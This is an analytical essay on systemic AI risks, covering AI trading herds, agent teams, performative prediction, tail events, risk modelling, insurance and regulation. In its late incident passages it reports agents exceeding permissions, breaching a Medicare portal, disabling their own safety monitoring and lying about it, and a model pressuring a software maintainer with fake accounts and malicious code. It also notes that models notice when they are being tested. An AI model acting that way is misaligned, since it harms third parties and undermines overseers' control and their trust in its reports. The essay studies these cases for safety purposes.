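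Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make crises more sudden. In their model, as Anand and colleagues summarise it, AI investors process information well, use the same data and act fast, so the market can switch abruptly from calm to crisis. This result is theoretical, and regulators have seen little sign of it so far. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) examined how AI could threaten the financial system, including through trading. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reported little evidence that firms used advanced AI for their main trading, lending or insurance decisions. One reason was that firms considered it too unpredictable. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly.

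In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned that shared models and data could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Bank of England is helping to simulate AI portfolio managers in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), partly to find out what makes them act alike. A selling spiral among AI traders in a real market is still a conjecture. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

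Safeguards could dampen such a spiral. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested in *Agents of change* (2026) that markets might need the equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, like the five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash.

Giving agents different information may also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across services with limited capacity. They wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, so the difference came from how choices were correlated within each group.

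Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators use prompts to calm AI traders. The prompts worked in their market, but requiring every firm to use the same one might make the traders more alike.

### Teams of agents that share a job

A team of agents can do worse than one agent alone, even when every member is the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. Each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

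No program could both keep patients safe and keep costs low, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them and sending everyone else home would already bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents did worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

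Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix a danger to patients when they noticed one. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but explained the news task much less well. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders at an accident each assume that someone else has called an ambulance.

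This is a failure of the group, but it isn't clearly feedback. The coders could not message one another, and most of the harm came from omissions. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program.

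*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, each working for a different user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. In each of its 77 scenarios, the users shared a limited resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, either as a percentage of the best possible outcome or as the percentage of cases that succeeded.

| What the users shared | Team whose agents could talk | Coordinator | What helped the team |
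|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 71% | 84% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
| A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

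The coordinator had an advantage because it received every user's request directly, but missing information does not explain the whole gap. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed.

Paliskara and colleagues also tested part of the loop directly by running teams whose agents could not message each other. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget fell from 30 to 7 percent of the best outcome. In the clinic, where agents could still see shared notes and the calendar, removing messages raised success from about 70 to 81 percent. The agents therefore did influence one another, which helped in the first setting and hurt in the second.

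None of this looks like a runaway process. As teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some models canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission several times per run, but runs where this happened usually scored higher. Paliskara and colleagues mention Anthropic research that comes closer to amplifying feedback, in which agents with incompatible goals escalated into a turf war. They also warn that a team lead is not always available, since agents belonging to strangers can meet in an unplanned shared workspace.

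### Predictions that change what they predict

Any AI system whose predictions affect people can learn from its own effects. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher charges push some of them into default. Say the default rate is 4 percent plus half the predicted rate. The model first predicts 4 percent, and 6 percent of borrowers default. The bank retrains the model on this result, so it predicts 6 percent, and 7 percent default. The next two rounds give default rates of 7.5 and 7.75 percent.

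The rate approaches 8 percent, where the prediction comes true and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, who introduced the theory of performative prediction in 2020, call such a point performatively stable. The bank's model is then perfectly accurate, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though its predictions cause half of the defaults.

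Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable rate. If each extra point of predicted default added 1.2 points to the real rate instead of half a point, the rate would rise from 8.8 percent to 14.6 and then 21.5, and keep climbing until the bank stopped lending. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining does reach a stable point, which are roughly that people's behaviour must not respond too strongly to the model.

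Others have extended the theory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe versions in which several firms retrain at once, or in which people lose trust in a model that predicts badly. Another version covers AI models that learn from text or images produced by earlier models, where retraining converges if the generated share of the training data is small enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a broad family of algorithms that learn continuously from new data can reach a form of stability without the earlier restrictions. A stable outcome can still be bad for the people it affects, as it is for the bank's borrowers.

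These mathematical results do not show how strong the loop is in any real bank, court or hiring office. The Music Lab experiment demonstrated a similar loop for song rankings, but a bank would have to run its own test. It could charge a random group of borrowers as if the model had predicted no defaults. If only 4 percent of them defaulted, compared with the usual 8 percent, the bank would know that its predictions were causing the difference. Halving the effect of predictions on its charges would then lower the stable default rate to about 5.3 percent.

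### Beliefs about AI

The expectation of an AI race could help to cause one. Suppose two companies must each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing, and each gets the following payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Rush | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would prefer that both be careful. But a company that thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will be careful expects a payoff of 4*q* from being careful and 2 + *q* from rushing, so it is careful only if *q* is above two thirds. If both companies put the chance at 60 percent, both rush, which confirms each company's fear that the other would.

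If the payoff for rushing against a careful rival were 5 instead of 3, each company would rush whatever it expected the other to do, so the race would not be self-fulfilling. Nobody outside the companies can observe their real payoffs, so the self-fulfilling race remains a conjecture. With the payoffs in the table, inspections that convinced each company that the other was being careful could be enough to prevent a race. If rushing is always the better choice, governments would have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties.

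The effect of AI news on prices is easier to show. According to the Bank of England's record, news of rapid AI progress contributed to a sell-off in software shares in early 2026. Worries about software companies spread to private credit funds that had lent to them. Some investors asked for their money back, and some funds limited withdrawals. The withdrawals could have turned into a run, but the committee judged that the effect on British financial stability had been limited.

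In another example, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The news site Bloomingbit reported that the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell sharply. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

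The fall shows that beliefs about AI can move a price, but that alone is not a feedback loop. A loop could form through the people whose computers secure the Bitcoin network, because they are paid in bitcoin. If the price drops, some of them switch off their machines, which makes the network cheaper to attack and gives bitcoin owners another reason to sell. There is no evidence that this happened in December. A sharp fall also doesn't make the case extreme, since Bitcoin has lost more than three quarters of its value twice since 2017.

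The two companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. That makes an attack less likely, but it may not calm a market, because owners who cannot tell whether their coins are at risk have a reason to sell just in case.

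## Preparing for AI failures that nobody has listed

Crashes among AI traders and races between AI companies are known possibilities, so people can study them before they happen. Nobody can design a specific defence against a failure that nobody has thought of, but people can think of more failures in advance, limit the damage any failure could do, and learn from small ones. Only some of these measures require estimates of probability, which are least reliable for the rarest failures.

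### Tail events and unknown unknowns

In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. For a student facing an exam, known knowns are questions that come up every year and the student can answer. Known unknowns also come up every year, but the student has not learned to answer them. Unknown knowns are questions the student never revised for but can answer anyway, and unknown unknowns are questions on topics the student has never heard of.

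Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts Black Swans in the last group. He defines them as tail events that were largely unpredictable to most people beforehand, so he counts COVID-19, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. What most people could predict is a poor standard for judging a government, because an AI disaster that researchers had described in detail could still be a Black Swan, and officials who had read the research could use the label as an excuse.

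His case for concentrating on tail events is stronger. A bet that wins $15 with a probability of 99.9 percent and otherwise loses $10,000 gains about $5 on average. If the chance of losing is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, it loses about $15 on average. Hendrycks concludes that cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable when nobody can estimate the probabilities this precisely, as with AI catastrophes. But the difficulty depends on the size of the loss. The bet breaks even when the chance of losing is about 0.15 percent. If the bettor could lose only $1,000, it would break even at about 1.5 percent, and both estimates would favour betting.

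He also warns against waiting for more data, because most new observations are ordinary cases, and we learn little about rare, extreme events from them. If an AI system completes 1,000 similar tasks without a disaster, its owner can be 95 percent confident only that disasters occur in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tasks without a disaster.

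Acting early also has a downside, since the effort may go into guarding against the wrong danger. Hendrycks calls one measure that avoids this problem "planning to plan". A government can decide in advance who will meet in an emergency, who can order an AI system to be shut down, and how companies will share information. It can do this without estimating probabilities or listing possible failures. These preparations may look wasteful if nothing happens, as Taleb's imaginary law on cockpit doors would have. But a decade without an emergency would not show that they worked, because it could also happen if they were useless.

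### Inventing catastrophes and putting numbers on them

The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes on an Atlanta street corner at 11 on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive material over the city. The instructions specify the date, wind direction and neighbourhoods affected.

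Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for AI. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The aim is to move as many as possible from the third group to the second, by repeating six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
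3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story.

Each scenario adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss, where λ is its yearly frequency and ξ its average cost. If an analyst outside the programme would have thought of the scenario with probability π, that analyst's estimate is too low on average by:

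(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect a $40 billion failure of the electricity grid once in 200 years, which adds $200 million a year to expected losses. An analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of this failure would underestimate those losses by $150 million a year on average.

This formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' figures, which may be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe offers no "reality check". They allow for random errors in the estimates but assume that these average out to zero. The errors will not average out if all the underwriters share a mistaken belief about AI. The formula also requires ξ to be finite, which it is not for a Pareto tail with an α of 1 or less and no upper limit.

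Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent overestimates, since a detailed story tends to seem more probable than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story have no reason to defend it and can give it a frequency close to zero. They still read its vivid details, so the separation probably reduces the bias without removing it.

The model treats catastrophes as independent, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that real ones may trigger others, as when attackers reuse a newly discovered weakness. Writers may also keep inventing variations on disasters they already know. Criminals could also learn from published stories. An AI system working against its overseers could avoid the actions they had prepared for and choose one that nobody had imagined. Some stories may therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

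The most dependable benefit of a disaster story is that it can identify useful precautions without an estimate of the disaster's probability. A good story includes a moment when somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. The AI company could have noticed the request and alerted the authorities, who could then have watched the laboratories able to make the substance. The same precautions would hinder many attacks that nobody has written about.

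### Tracing the path from hazard to harm

A risk model has to fill gaps that a story can leave. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two tasks done together. Analysts first lay out each step from a source of danger to actual harm, then estimate how likely the steps are and how much harm would follow.

AI companies mostly publish tests of what their models can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how many attackers there are, which targets they would choose or how much damage they would cause. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat such scores as inputs to a risk model. They distinguish risk models from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case does not try to cover every way the system could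 cause harm.

Published risk models for AI usually cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often leave out part of the path to harm. Many also neglect the connections between steps. Suppose a dangerous action must get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if the safeguards rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it disables all of them one time in 1,000, they fail together about 1,000 times as often. An analyst who got each failure rate right but assumed the failures were independent would miss this.

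A risk model leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of, which in effect gives that failure a probability of zero. Hendrycks makes this objection to detailed statistical models of risk in general. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a model's total risk estimate with a fixed limit. A regulator who does this should treat the total as a minimum, unless the analysts have overestimated the risks they included.

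Part of the answer may be to require some guarantees that do not depend on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine such guarantees with probability estimates. A nuclear engineer, for example, may have to show that a reactor would survive the rupture of a major pipe, however unlikely the rupture. Developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees about what an advanced AI model will do, because they train it on data instead of designing its parts one by one. They can more easily guarantee things about the model's surroundings. An AI agent without the password to a bank account cannot use that password to empty the account, whatever its goals, though it might find another way in.

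### Who pays for the largest losses

Insurers have to price failures even when their data are poor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for insuring AI agents and reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over those two years, incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent, although the number of incidents roughly quadrupled.

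They also see signs of a thickening tail, meaning that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies.

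These cases do not show that the tail has become fatter. If the number of incidents quadruples, the largest one will usually be bigger even when the distribution stays the same. With a Pareto tail and an α of 1, the typical size of the largest incident also quadruples. A fatter tail would mean a lower α, and a handful of lawsuits cannot establish that α has fallen. Trout and colleagues call the data behind their indices too noisy for strong conclusions. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in the subject.

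Their evidence that many losses could happen together is more convincing. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

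Insurers need probabilities to set prices, but past claims are a poor guide to AI because it is changing quickly. The length of tasks that agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each customer's system regularly. These tests can reveal common faults but are unlikely to show how often a rare disaster will occur.

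An insurer can cap its payouts without estimating how likely a failure is, but the cap protects only the insurer. Over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so many insurers may not know how much they could owe. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. The remaining losses would fall on the victims, the companies responsible or taxpayers, unless someone arranged beforehand to share them.

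American nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring against AI disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. The companies building the most advanced AI models could insure one another in a similar way. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

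Arrangements as large as the nuclear industry's would cover less than a tenth of the roughly $150 billion that the September 11 attacks cost the United States, and less than a thousandth of the $20 trillion that Trout and colleagues give for COVID-19. A joint fund could also fail when its members most needed it, because there are only a few leading AI companies and a disaster caused by one could make investors abandon them all. Above some level of damage, the government will therefore end up paying, whether or not it has promised to. A promise made in advance at least lets it charge the companies and set safety conditions, though a free guarantee could encourage them to take more risks.

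Waiting until after a disaster to decide how to insure AI risks could make the damage worse. After September 11, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major construction projects. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. That figure is highly uncertain, but this kind of feedback has happened before. Insurance also can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

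### Learning from failures that people survive

Insurers have sometimes made an activity safer by studying claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists set up a project that pooled confidential claims records and used them to improve practice. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The method worked partly because the accidents were frequent enough to study and each one killed at most one patient.

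Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety to work in a similar way and become antifragile, improving through exposure to shocks. They define a Black Swan as a large gap between two values:

Δ(*t*) = V(π*) − V(π†)

Here π* is the best course of action in the real world, π† is the one that looks best according to the developers' model at time *t*, and V is the average result each would actually produce.

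Suppose an AI agent deletes duplicate files for a company. Deleting them immediately appears to save $100 per run, while making a backup first saves $90. The developers have overlooked a fault that destroys the company's database once in 10,000 runs, which costs $1 million if there is no backup. That loss averages $100 per run, so deleting immediately actually saves nothing on average, $90 less than backing up first.

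The gap exists from the first run, perhaps years before the database disappears, so the definition describes a hidden mistake more than an event. An exaggerated fear can also create a gap by ruling out the best action. Calculating the gap requires the true probabilities, which the developers don't know.

Jin and Lee say that Black Swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem they rely on shows that in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, someone could hold mistaken beliefs that lead to disaster. It does not prove that every developer will hold such beliefs. Their stronger evidence is that users have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of chatbots that had passed extensive tests.

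They call a system antifragile if its average gap shrinks over time and fragile if the gap grows. They recommend shrinking the gap by deliberately causing failures in simulations and other closed-off settings, inviting outsiders to attack the system, and updating the developers' model after each discovery. These steps don't require knowing how likely a failure is.

One objection is that people can't learn from a failure that destroys them. Jin and Lee partly answer this by limiting their experiments to recoverable failures, but they admit that reducing the gap remains an open problem when catastrophes are rare and conditions change quickly. Studying small failures also helps only if they resemble the large ones. A company could fix a thousand cases of agents deleting files and learn little about an agent that hides what it is doing.

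Incident reports published in 2026 provide a partial test of this approach. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month. In the most serious, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, so this was a failure people could learn from without serious harm, but the officials responsible for the portal could not do so for about three months.

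*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two more cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation. Without an explanation, engineers can block the particular action but cannot tell which other actions have the same cause.

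The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

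Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is what learning from failure should produce. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test. The reports therefore show that companies and institutes can find unexpected failures before they become disasters, but not that the gap is shrinking. OpenAI's 19 cases can't show that either without the number of tasks the agents performed and the number of failures that went unnoticed.

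### Rules for harms that have not happened

A company that discovers a failure may prefer to keep it quiet, and the people it endangers may have no contract with the company. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that market pressure will not solve this problem, because AI companies do not bear the cost of harm spread across society. He proposes five principles for regulators:

1. Anticipate large-scale harm to society and try to reduce it.
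2. Use a variety of measures that are unlikely to fail together.
3. Make sure the rules can scale up.
4. Keep testing new kinds of regulation.
5. Give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

The first principle faces what lawyers call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to control. Kolt suggests that governments measure what the most advanced AI systems can do, require companies to disclose the results of their own checks, and protect employees who report dangers. Governments can do all of this without estimating how likely a failure is, but applying the fifth principle requires at least a rough estimate, because otherwise any sufficiently frightening story could block any technology.

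Kolt criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for treating AI like a consumer product that might injure its user. The draft would have banned certain manipulative systems only if they were likely to cause a person physical or psychological harm. A chatbot that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of voters might therefore have escaped the ban.

The final Act meets part of this criticism. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole and to report serious incidents. Touzet and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice asks companies to model those risks. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. From December 2026, the amendment also bans AI apps that create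 fake nude images. People had already suffered that harm, so it was much easier to write a law against it than against a harm nobody has seen.

Several proposals made in 2026 would slow AI development to give people more time to find such harms. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow development. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

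The government would need some estimate of danger to decide which training to block, but the waiting period applies without one. Its value depends on how often a hidden fault appears. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in 90 days is about 95 percent if it appears once a month on average, but only 22 percent if it appears once a year. For the wait to help, someone also has to report the fault promptly. The Australian government learned of the June breach about three months later, so a 90-day wait could have ended before the government knew anything was wrong.

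Amodei's plan combines several measures, as Kolt's second principle recommends, but they could still fail together. Risk assessors, outside testers and in-house evaluators may all rely on similar tests, and a model that can detect one test may detect the others. Limits on what an AI system can physically reach would be a useful addition, because they work even if the model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring.

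David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei has a commercial interest, and Anthropic could afford heavy paperwork more easily than a smaller rival could. That is a good reason to apply the rules only to the most powerful models and to let independent officials write them. The objection applies less to the waiting period, which would most burden companies that already have a much stronger model to use.

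A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which has not become law, goes much further. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. Like the waiting period, a ban does not require anyone to calculate the chance of a disaster. But it could sacrifice far more, because it would also block benefits that nobody has listed. Congress would still have to decide whether the danger justified losing them.
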